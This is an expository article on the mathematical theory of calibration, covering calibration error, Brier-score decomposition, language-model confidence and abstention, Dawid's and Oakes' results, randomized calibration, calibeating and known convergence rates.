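# Theoretical limits on an AI system being calibrated about its own ignorance

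## What it means to be calibrated about one's own ignorance

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of the events to which it assigns 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run. Most later work starts from this definition, which Dawid gave in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) while proving a theorem about Bayesian forecasters. A forecaster here is any person or system that states a probability before learning the outcome, such as a meteorologist, a statistical model, or a language model that attaches a percentage to its answer.

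A forecaster can also predict its own success. A system that answers a question and adds "60%" has forecast a 60% chance that its answer is correct and a 40% chance that it is wrong. If 40% of the answers it marks this way are wrong, the system is calibrated about its own ignorance. Statisticians and computer scientists have spent four decades working out when a forecaster can guarantee such agreement, and some of their theorems are impossibility results. More recent theorems concern hallucination, in which a language model gives a definite answer that is false. People cite them to argue that hallucination can never be solved. The theorems use different definitions of "calibrated", which affects how much each one proves.

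### Measuring the gap

To measure calibration, sort the forecasts by their value. For each value p, let n(p) be the number of times the forecaster used it and m(p) the number of those times the event happened. A forecaster with perfect calibration has m(p) = p × n(p) at every value. Calibration error adds up the departures, here in the notation of Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*:

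$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{p} \left| m(p) - p \cdot n(p) \right|$$

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and uses three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers that calibration requires | Correct answers in fact | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The cumulative calibration error is 5 + 0 + 3 = 8. This total can grow with the number of forecasts; dividing it by 100 gives an average of 0.08. Many papers call either version the expected calibration error, or ECE.

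The absolute value signs matter because this system is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 30%. Without the signs, the two errors would partly cancel, leaving a gap of only 2 between the 69 successes expected from the stated confidences and the 67 that occurred. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines calibration as agreement between such totals on whatever set of events one cares about, and treats agreement at each forecast value as a special case. Most of the theorems use this special case.

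Calibration error computed separately for each distinct forecast value can jump when the forecasts barely change. Suppose a system gives thirty answers at 60% confidence, 18 of them correct, and then replaces those forecasts with thirty slightly different numbers, 60.01%, 60.02% and so on. Each answer is now in its own group. The 18 correct answers contribute a gap of about 0.4 each and the 12 wrong ones about 0.6 each, so the total error for these answers rises from 0 to roughly 14, although no user would notice the change. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) uses an example of this kind to motivate smooth calibration error, which treats nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same. Experimenters usually use a cruder method and group forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width.

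### Calibration without knowledge

A system that is right on 60 of 100 questions and attaches 60% confidence to every answer has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. Such a system is a base-rate forecaster, meaning it always states the overall frequency of the event. It is the standard example of why calibration shouldn't be taken as a sign of knowledge.

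The Brier score makes the warning exact. It is the mean squared error of the forecasts: count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract the stated confidence, square the difference, and average over all answers. Lower is better. Now look only at the answers that share a stated confidence p, and write q for the fraction of them that are correct. Their mean squared distance from p is the variance of the outcomes within the group plus the squared error of the label:

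$$q(1-q) + (q-p)^2$$

Averaging over all the groups, weighted by size, gives the decomposition in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022): Brier score = refinement score + calibration score. The calibration score measures how far the labels are from the truth, and it is zero exactly when calibration error is zero. The refinement score measures how mixed the groups are. A low refinement score means the forecaster has separated the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong.

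Here are four systems that each get 60 of 100 questions right. The second and third split their answers into the same two halves, one with 45 of 50 correct and one with 15 of 50.

| Stated confidence | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the better half, 30% on the worse | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 70% on the better half, 50% on the worse | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
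| 100% on the correct answers, 0% on the wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 70/50 system is miscalibrated but still beats the perfectly calibrated base-rate forecaster, because it sorts answers informatively and its labels are only somewhat off. Labels are also easier to fix than sorting. Anyone with a record of past answers can see that those labelled "70%" were right 90% of the time and correct the label, but relabelling can't separate answers that the system has lumped together. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert similarly argue that statistical correction can always fix a forecast's reliability (the match between label and frequency) but cannot improve its resolution (the ability to separate different cases).

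All of this also applies beyond squared error. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Sanders found the two components of the Brier score in 1963, and DeGroot and Fienberg showed twenty years later that proper scoring rules in general have them. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster does best by stating the probability it actually believes. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that scores for whole sequences of forecasts split in the corresponding way.

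A poor refinement score is not always a sign of ignorance. Foster and Hart note that if rain falls independently each day with probability one half, every forecaster's refinement score ends up near 0.25, because there is no pattern to find.

### Three places to read a language model's confidence

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so one can read off the probability of the tokens in its answer. One can also ask the model to state its confidence in the answer as a percentage. A third method is to let the model abstain, or decline to give a definite answer (for instance by saying "I don't know"), and see which questions it answers.

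These readings agree less than one might expect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared all three in the same four models. Each model answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. The study recorded the probability of the chosen option and, in a separate step, asked the model for a verbal rating of the same answer. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The study then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. Each measure helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after controlling for the other, although the verbal ratings predicted less well which answers were correct.

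Even one of these readings can give different results depending on how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when they computed its token probability. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. The models were fairly small, but the shift in probability also appeared in four larger ones. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows what was measured and how.

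The theory of hallucination also distinguishes two kinds of calibration. *Calibration of stated confidence* is agreement between the confidence attached to answers and how often those answers are correct. *Calibration of text probabilities* is agreement between the probability a model gives to classes of text and how often such text occurs in the distribution its training data came from, whether or not the text is correct. For example, a model whose training data didn't include a certain person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. If birthdays in the training distribution are also spread evenly, the model's text probabilities are calibrated, but a date drawn from them is wrong 364 times out of 365. The same system could still express its ignorance accurately by attaching "0.3%" to the date or by abstaining.

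Hallucination and calibration error are also separate quantities, as two extreme cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) show. Suppose a model attaches 0% confidence to every answer. If all its answers are false, it has no calibration error but hallucinates every time. If they are all correct, it never hallucinates but has the largest possible calibration error.

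### When to answer and when to abstain

Confidence becomes useful when somebody acts on it. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit and getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 3, so carrying it is the better choice when the chance of rain exceeds 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, the total loss expected from using any such threshold equals the total loss actually incurred, so 25% is the best threshold in practice too. This also holds for a forecaster that always predicts the base rate, but its user will carry the umbrella either every day or never.

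Suppose a system scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and t for abstaining, where t is between 0 and 1. If its confidence is p, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so it should answer only when p exceeds t. An equivalent scheme with the same threshold penalizes errors instead of rewarding abstention. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

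The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. At a penalty of 3, answering has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Most tests of language models give abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so the threshold is zero and any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

The rule, known as Chow's rule, goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to place the true probability on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

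The next table applies the rule to the systems above, plus an overconfident one that states 80% confidence on the half of the questions where only 30% of its answers are correct. Each cell gives the total score on 100 questions under the penalty scheme, then the coverage (the share of questions that get a definite answer).

| Stated confidence (better half / worse half) | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
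| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% / 60% | 20 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 90% / 30% | 40 (50%) | 30 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| 70% / 50% | 40 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 90% / 80% | 20 (100%) | −60 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

The base-rate forecaster can only answer every question or none. The 70/50 system loses no points at t = 0.5 but misses out on 30 at t = 0.75, where it withholds answers worth giving because its confidence labels are too low. Scores lower than a system would get by never answering come from overconfidence.

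In practice, abstaining also loses correct answers. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the remaining 56.6%. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose to 69.1%, but it gave up about 34 correct answers per hundred questions to avoid about 23 wrong ones. This improves the overall score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a correct answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold t of roughly 0.6. The researchers also told the model which threshold to use. When its token-based confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but according to their fitted curve it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%.

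### Where the questions come from

Every guarantee of calibration rests on an assumption about the source of the questions, and three assumptions cover most of the theory.

The easiest case is a fixed distribution, where past and future questions are independent draws from the same source. A good record is then evidence of future calibration, and Höltgen adapts a standard inequality to show how strong that evidence is. If a system's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2 over a whole population of questions, a gap below 0.05 will appear in at most about 10% of samples of 200 questions and 0.4% of samples of 500. *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (2016) points out that the usual methods of correcting a model's labels assume a fixed distribution and may fail without one.

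When the distribution changes, a system faces questions from a different source than the ones in its record. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) give a simple example in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*. The chance of a positive outcome alternated between 10% and 90% across bands of an input variable x. This relationship never changed, but the typical value of x drifted upward. A model trained on the first 1,000 points was accurate and well calibrated in the range it had seen. By the last 500 of the 6,000 points, its forecasts were high where the true chance was low and low where it was high, and nothing in its early record had indicated that this would happen.

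The harshest assumption is that an adversary is trying to make the forecaster look as bad as possible. In the version that Dai and Fishelson study, the forecaster picks a probability and the adversary picks the outcome simultaneously, and then each sees the other's choice. The adversary can use the whole history but not the current forecast. When the questions have settled answers, such as what the capital of Australia is, the adversary cannot change the answers, but it can choose which question comes next.

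Hardly anyone thinks the world behaves like an adversary. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) remarks that nature is unlikely to be conspiring against weather forecasts. But a guarantee against an adversary is attractive because it holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so it requires no assumptions about the future. The guarantee covers calibration but not refinement. Gupta and Ramdas observe that algorithms that achieve it without using the features of each case end up forecasting close to the running average of past outcomes, which makes them similar to the base-rate forecaster.

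## Why a deterministic forecaster can always be defeated, and how randomizing helps

When an adversary picks the outcomes, a forecaster that computes each forecast from the past by a fixed rule cannot guarantee calibration, but one that randomizes its forecasts can. Both results came from work on a puzzle about Bayesian forecasters.

### A Bayesian is certain of being calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster starts from a prior, a probability distribution over everything that might happen, and conditions it on what has happened so far. Dawid imagined such a forecaster predicting rain each day and learning each outcome before the next forecast. He required only coherence, which means roughly that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability. An auditor then selects days to check, using any rule that relies only on what was known the day before each one. The auditor compares the share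 of selected days on which it rained with the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that if the auditor selects infinitely many days, the difference shrinks to zero with probability one under the forecaster's own prior. Selecting the days with a forecast close to 30% gives ordinary calibration at 30%.

The proof relies on a forecaster expecting no bias in its own forecasts. Each day's error is the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. Given everything known the day before, the forecaster's expected error is zero, and the variance of the error is at most 1/4. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and their sum over k selected days is typically no larger than about half the square root of k. Dawid made this exact by dividing the error on the kth selected day by k. The running total of these scaled errors has variance at most ¼(1 + 1/4 +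 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, however long it runs. The total therefore converges to a limit, which implies that the average error converges to zero.

The theorem describes the forecaster's opinion of itself, which can be hard to change. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that it thinks the day's maximum is as likely to exceed as not. Under its own prior, each day is a fair coin toss, independent of the past. If the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster must regard this as an accident with a probability below one in a billion. It can't conclude that its forecasts run low and adjust the next one, because its next forecast is already conditioned on that record.

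Dawid found this troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and he thought a rational person should not give probability zero to something that might well happen. He concluded that forecasters should treat their priors as tentatively as they would statistical software, and replace them when the record looks bad, even though doing so is incoherent. The statistician Joseph Kadane was less worried. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, he pointed out that stating such a prior would mean anticipating every future observation and discovery and deciding in advance how much each would matter, which nobody can do. Someone who had done it would already have planned a response to a long run of bad forecasts, and would have no reason to change the plan when the run came.

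The certainty also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who knows all previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, while one who doesn't learn them expects this only under a further condition. A system that answers a long list of questions without learning which answers were right is like the second forecaster.

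### Rain whenever the forecast is below one half

Dawid asked whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, and thought it doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985) ruled it out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. He supposed that whenever the forecast is x, the true chance of rain is f(x), where f is a function for which f(x) never equals x. On days with a forecast of 30%, it then rains with long-run frequency f(30%), which is not 30%.

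An even simpler adversary needs no chance at all. It makes rain fall when the forecast is below 50%, and keeps the day dry otherwise. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), attributes the result to Oakes and to a comment that Dawid published in reply to him in 1985. To see how much damage this adversary does, look at the n(p) days on which the forecaster used some value p. If p is below 1/2, it rained on all n(p) days, and the gap is (1 − p) × n(p), which is more than half of n(p). If p is 1/2 or more, it never rained, and the gap is p × n(p), which is at least half of n(p). Adding up over all values gives, for T days,

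$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{p<1/2}(1-p)\,n(p)+\sum_{p\ge 1/2}p\,n(p)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_p n(p)=\frac{T}{2}$$

The average error never falls below 0.5. A forecaster that says 50% every day has an average error of exactly 0.5, because it never rains.

Learning from the record doesn't help against the adversary. One of Dawid's examples is a Bayesian who thinks that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, and who initially considers all values of that chance equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, this forecaster states a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) that it will rain the next day.

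| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 50% | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 33% | rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 50% | dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 40% | rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 43% | rain |

The pattern continues forever. It rains on half the days and the forecasts approach 50%, so they would eventually look calibrated on a chart with wide bins. But somebody who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is 50% or more will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. This Bayesian forecaster is wrongly certain of being calibrated, which is consistent with Dawid's theorem because its prior gives the alternating sequence probability zero.

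A deterministic forecast is a function of the past, so an adversary who knows the procedure can compute the forecast without seeing it, and could even write out in advance the whole sequence of outcomes that defeats the forecaster. Requiring the forecaster and the adversary to move at the same time therefore offers no protection.

The table also suggests that the impossibility depends on treating nearly equal forecasts as different. The forecasts on wet days end up slightly below those on dry days, and calibration error counts them separately. Smooth calibration error pools nearly equal forecasts, so deterministic forecasters can keep it small on every sequence, as Ji and Gu recount.

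### Is the Bayesian's certainty arrogant?

The adversary's sequences might be too unusual to matter. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences, but an uncountable set can still be negligible. Dawid replied that any Bayesian whose forecasts a computer could calculate assigns probability zero to the sequences that defeat all such forecasters.

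Belot tried to undercut that reply with a different notion of size, taken from topology. Two players build an infinite sequence of wet and dry days by taking turns, each adding as many days as they like. The first player wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the second wants it to fail. On each turn the second player follows the rule above, with rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, until the average error is at least 0.25 on the low-forecast days or below −0.25 on the high-forecast days. A long enough turn always achieves this, because each low-forecast day added has an error of at least 0.5 and each high-forecast day added has an error of −0.5 or lower. Even if the first player then repairs the record, the second can spoil it again on the next turn, so the forecaster never ends up calibrated. Topologists call a set "meagre" when the second player can always keep the sequence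 out of it, and they treat properties that hold outside a meagre set as typical. The sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set, so in this sense every forecaster typically fails.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, uses this and similar results to criticize Bayesianism as a theory of rationality ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Some learning problems are easy for a Bayesian, such as finding a coin's bias from its tosses, while others are close to hopeless, such as deciding whether a number is rational from its digits, revealed one at a time. An outsider can see this difference in difficulty, but a Bayesian gives probability one to eventual success in both cases. Belot concludes that the theory requires a kind of arrogance, since it demands certainty of success at tasks where failure is typical.

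The argument depends on how much weight "typical" carries, and there is reason to discount it. By the same topological standard, a typical infinite sequence of heads and tails has no long-run frequency of heads, because the second player can always add a huge run of heads and, on the next turn, a still longer run of tails, yet few people expect coins to behave this way. Belot himself notes that the topological notion of a small set can conflict with the probabilistic one, so that a set may be negligible in one sense while its complement is negligible in the other.

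Bayesians have also answered by giving up an assumption. In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) points out that Belot's argument doesn't apply to Bayesians who think rationality doesn't require countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian may rationally be less than certain of converging to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart develop this reply further in *For Bayesians Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, which accepts Belot's argument against Bayesians with precise probabilities and proposes using imprecise ones instead.

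Dropping countable additivity leaves a coherent forecaster less room to doubt its own calibration than it may seem to. Dawid suspected that his conclusion would survive the change in some form, and over a finite number of days it does. Over the first 1,000 days, the variance of the forecaster's average error is at most 1/4,000 under its own probabilities. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the probability it can give to an average error above 0.1 in size to 2.5%, using only finite sums. So the forecaster can doubt that it will be calibrated in the infinite long run, but it must still be confident that its average error over those 1,000 days will be small. That confidence is also misplaced against the adversary, since a forecaster that always says 50% will see no rain and have an average error of 0.5 in size.

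### What randomizing makes possible

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated against any sequence of outcomes. On each day the forecaster might, for example, announce 70% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. The adversary may know these odds but has to choose the outcome without seeing which forecast is drawn. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that the result seemed so implausible that several journals rejected the paper without review, saying it "cannot be true". It first appeared as a technical report in 1991.

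Hart had found a short proof in 1995. It uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies to games between two players who each have finitely many strategies and may randomize among them. If the forecaster has a reply to each of the adversary's randomized strategies that keeps the expected error below a certain level, the theorem guarantees that the forecaster also has a single randomized strategy that keeps it below that level against every adversary.

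A player who has a good reply to each opponent doesn't necessarily have one reply that works against all of them. Randomizing can provide one, as in matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and the first wins if the faces match. If the first player knows how often her opponent shows heads, she can win at least half the time by showing whichever face he favours. If she knows nothing about him, she can still win half the time by tossing her coin, which no fixed choice of heads or tails would guarantee.

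For calibration, the theorem allows the analysis to begin with a much easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's rule and can therefore work out the true chance of rain each day, given the history. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration (2026)* explains why announcing that exact chance would be a mistake. If the chance were slightly different every day, no forecast value would occur twice, so the daily errors would not cancel and the total would grow in proportion to T.

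The remedy is rounding. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and announce the midpoint of the interval that contains the true chance. Two kinds of error remain. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2m), so over T days it adds at most T/(2m). The rest is chance variation in the weather. On n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from the sum of the true chances by at most half the square root of n, for the same reason as in Dawid's proof. The worst case is when the forecaster uses all m values equally often, T/m times each. The noise then adds up to m times half the square root of T/m, which is half the square root of mT. Together,

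$$\text{expected calibration error}\;\le\;\frac{T}{2m}+\frac{\sqrt{mT}}{2}$$

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the days over more values, so the noise averages out less at each one. Choosing m = T^(1/3) makes both terms equal to half of T^(2/3), for a total of T^(2/3). With T = 1,000,000 days, this gives a grid of 100 values (0.5%, 1.5%, and so on up to 99.5%).

| Grid values m | Rounding error, at most | Noise, at most | Total | Average per day |
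| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 51,581 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,811 | 16,311 | 0.016 |

A grid of about 159 values would lower the total a little further, to roughly 9,450, but the exponent 2/3 would stay the same.

So far the forecaster has known the adversary's rule, but the minimax theorem removes that requirement. The theorem applies because a fixed number of days T, a finite grid of forecasts and two kinds of weather give each side only finitely many strategies. Since the forecaster could keep the expected error to T^(2/3) after learning the adversary's rule, some randomized strategy achieves the same bound without learning it. The expected error per day is then at most 0.1 after 1,000 days, 0.01 after a million and 0.001 after a billion.

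The proof shows that such a strategy exists but does not construct it, and Dai and Fishelson note that the minimax step gives no efficient algorithm. A forecaster can do slightly better than T^(2/3) by departing from honest rounding so that more of its errors cancel.

### Tossing a coin between neighbouring forecasts

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a simple, explicit procedure that needs only a tally for each forecast value. The possible forecasts are 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each value x, the procedure tracks the excess G(x), which is the number of rainy days on which the forecast was x, minus x times the total number of days with that forecast. G(x) is positive if it has rained too often on those days and negative if it has rained too rarely.

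If some value has an excess of zero, the forecaster chooses that value. Otherwise the excess must be positive at a forecast of 0 and negative at a forecast of 1, because the frequency of rain can't be below 0 or above 1. The excess must therefore change from positive to negative between two neighbouring values. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of their excesses.

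Suppose the grid has steps of 10%, the excess is +6 at 40%, and it is −3 at 50%. The procedure forecasts 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The sum of the squares of all the excesses measures progress. Each day, this sum changes by twice the current excess times the day's error, plus a small term that becomes negligible in the long run. The table gives the excess times the error for each case.

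| Forecast drawn | Probability | If it rains | If it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1/3 | +3.6 | −2.4 |
| 50% | 2/3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Average | | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The average is the same in both columns, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. The remaining 0.2 comes from the 10-point distance between the two forecasts and shrinks with a finer grid. Without the coin toss, the adversary could increase the sum by choosing rain after a forecast of 40%, or a dry day after 50%.

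A variant that uses the average error at each forecast value instead of the total excess reduces the long-run average calibration error to 1/(2N). No procedure on this grid can guarantee less, because the adversary can make it rain each day with probability 1/(2N), halfway between the two lowest forecasts. For a grid with steps of one percentage point, the guaranteed bound is 0.005, and the coin toss never moves the forecast by more than one point. This small amount of randomness is enough to provide a guarantee that a deterministic forecaster cannot have, which fits with how fine a distinction the adversary was exploiting.

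The guarantee holds only if the outcome is fixed before anyone who can influence it sees the result of the draw. In the example, an adversary that could see the draw would choose rain after 40% and a dry day after 50%. The average in the table would then be 1/3 × 3.6 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 2.2, eleven times as large as before, and over many days the adversary would win just as it does against a deterministic forecaster. As Belot remarks, randomizing makes no difference by itself if nature can respond to the probability the forecaster announces. The condition is always met for questions with settled answers, but it can fail when people react to a published forecast.

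### Passing the test without knowing anything

The procedure uses only a tally of past weather for each forecast, with no barometer readings or knowledge of the seasons. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting" because it makes today's error tend to offset yesterday's. They also think it may make impressive track records less mysterious. For example, the election and sports site FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance to 107,962 events, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart don't claim that such forecasters hedge in this way on purpose, only that good calibration is easy enough to achieve that it shouldn't surprise anyone.

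The drawback is that a client who judges forecasters only by calibration can't tell a meteorologist from someone who knows no meteorology and randomizes forecasts using a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

Changing the test doesn't easily solve the problem, because very little in Hart's argument is specific to calibration. The argument applies to any test that runs for a fixed number of days and depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, provided that a forecaster who knows the true chances, rounded to some finite grid, passes with probability at least 95% whatever those chances are. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some randomized strategy passes with probability at least 95% without any knowledge of the chances. Alvaro Sandroni published a general result of this kind in 2003.

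There are ways around it, though each has a drawback. The minimax theorem can fail when players have infinitely many strategies. In Hart's example, each player names a whole number and the higher one wins. A player who knows how the opponent chooses can nearly always win, but no strategy wins against everyone. In 2006, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg constructed tests that resist manipulation. The would-be expert states a probability distribution over infinite sequences, and the tester judges it against the whole sequence that occurs. They showed that some test passes the true distribution with probability one but fails every pretender on uncountably many sequences, however the pretender randomizes. This is a weak safeguard in practice, since no tester sees an infinite sequence and the sequences on which a given pretender fails may be improbable.

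A more practical option is to compare forecasters instead of setting a pass mark. Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score, which includes refinement as well as calibration. No fixed Brier score could serve as a pass mark in the sense above, because any mark stricter than 0.25 would fail a truthful expert when the weather is a fair coin toss. But the score can still rank two forecasters on the same days, and a randomized procedure has no general way to match a rival who has spotted a pattern.

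Calibration is still useful as a convention between forecasters and the people who act on their forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer that had used an uncalibrated sales forecast for years, so its buyers had learned to order more than it suggested. When a new forecast arrived that was calibrated and much more accurate, the company lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

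### Gaining calibration without losing knowledge

If an expert's forecasts are informative but labelled with the wrong probabilities, replacing them with a hedging procedure would discard the expertise. Correcting the probabilities afterwards would preserve it, but too late for anyone to use the forecasts. Foster and Hart showed that a forecaster can make the correction as it goes along. They call the result "calibeating" because the corrected forecasts beat the original Brier score by the original calibration score.

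The method replaces each of the expert's forecasts with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same original forecast. If the expert says 70% and it has rained on 45 of the 50 earlier days with that forecast, the new forecast is 90%. The original forecasts only sort the days into groups, so the expert could call the days "red" and "blue" instead.

The obvious worry is that past frequencies may be a poor guide if the weather keeps changing. Foster and Hart dispose of it with an identity about averages. Take the outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in one group and compare two sums of squared errors, one measured from the final average of the group and the other measured, for each outcome, from the average of the outcomes before it. If x̄ᵢ stands for the average of the first i outcomes, with any starting guess between 0 and 1 for i = 0, the first sum falls short of the second by exactly

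$$(x_1-\bar{x}_0)^2+\frac{(x_2-\bar{x}_1)^2}{2}+\frac{(x_3-\bar{x}_2)^2}{3}+\dots+\frac{(x_n-\bar{x}_{n-1})^2}{n}$$

Each squared error is at most 1, so the penalty for not knowing the final average is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. This holds for any outcomes in any order, with no assumption that the frequencies settle down. If the original forecaster uses b different labels, then after t days

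$$\text{new Brier score}\;\le\;\text{original refinement score}+\frac{b\,(\ln t+1)}{t}$$

In the earlier example, the system's labels of 70% and 50% should have been 90% and 30%, and its Brier score was 0.15 for refinement plus 0.04 for calibration. With two labels, the extra term in the bound is about 0.11 after 100 questions, which is too large to guarantee any improvement. The term falls below 0.04 after about 340 questions, and from then on the corrected forecasts are sure to have the lower score if the original pattern holds. After 10,000 questions the bound is 0.152, close to the ideal 0.15.

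This procedure is deterministic and works against an adversary, but it guarantees a bound on the Brier score, and the corrected forecasts need not be calibrated. If the expert gives the same label every day, the procedure forecasts the frequency of rain so far. The adversary that makes it rain when the forecast is below 50% then produces the same alternation of wet and dry days as before. Foster and Hart therefore add a randomized version, which combines the correction with a random choice between nearby forecasts. In the long run, up to an error set by the grid, its forecasts are calibrated and their Brier score is no higher than the expert's refinement score. Foster and Hart also extend the method to several experts, so that one set of calibrated forecasts calibeats them all.

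## How quickly calibration error can be reduced

Hart's minimax argument proves that a randomized forecaster can keep its expected calibration error to at most T^(2/3) after T forecasts. Some error is unavoidable because of chance. If an adversary decides the weather by tossing a fair coin and the forecaster always says 50%, the number of rainy days will differ from T/2 by about 0.4√T on average, or 400 days in a million. For two decades nobody could narrow the gap between the lower bound of order T^(1/2) and the upper bound of T^(2/3).

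### The known range

Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, constructed an adversary that forces an error of order T^0.528 on every forecaster. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised this to T^0.54389. They also proved that some forecaster has an error below T^(2/3), but didn't work out how far below. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave a figure of T^0.662942288 for this upper bound.

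An error of T^a over T forecasts is an average error of T^(a−1). Ignoring constant factors, an average of 1% therefore takes 100^(1/(1−a)) forecasts.

| Exponent | Status | Forecasts for an average error of 1% | For 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 | achievable since the 1990s | 1,000,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.6629 | achievable | 860,000 | 800 million |
| 0.54389 | no forecaster can guarantee less | 24,000 | 3.8 million |
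| 0.5 | the old lower bound, from coin tosses | 10,000 | 1 million |

The best possible exponent lies between 0.54389 and 0.6629, so how quickly calibration error can be reduced in practice is still an open question. Someone may still find a forecaster that needs tens of thousands of forecasts where current ones need hundreds of thousands.

Like Hart's, the forecasters of Dagan and colleagues and of Dai and Fishelson rest on the minimax theorem and so come with no efficient algorithm. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, gives an explicit forecaster that has an error bound below T^(2/3) and runs in about T^(7/2) log T steps. This is efficient by the standards of complexity theory, but a million forecasts would take more than 10^21 steps.

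All these rates are for events with two possible outcomes. They apply to a system that states how likely its answer is to be correct, since the answer is either correct or not. Forecasts that spread probability over many outcomes are harder to calibrate. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) proves that with d possible outcomes, reaching an average calibration error of ε requires at least roughly d^(log(1/ε)) forecasts. The bound holds even if the adversary reveals the true probabilities before each forecast.

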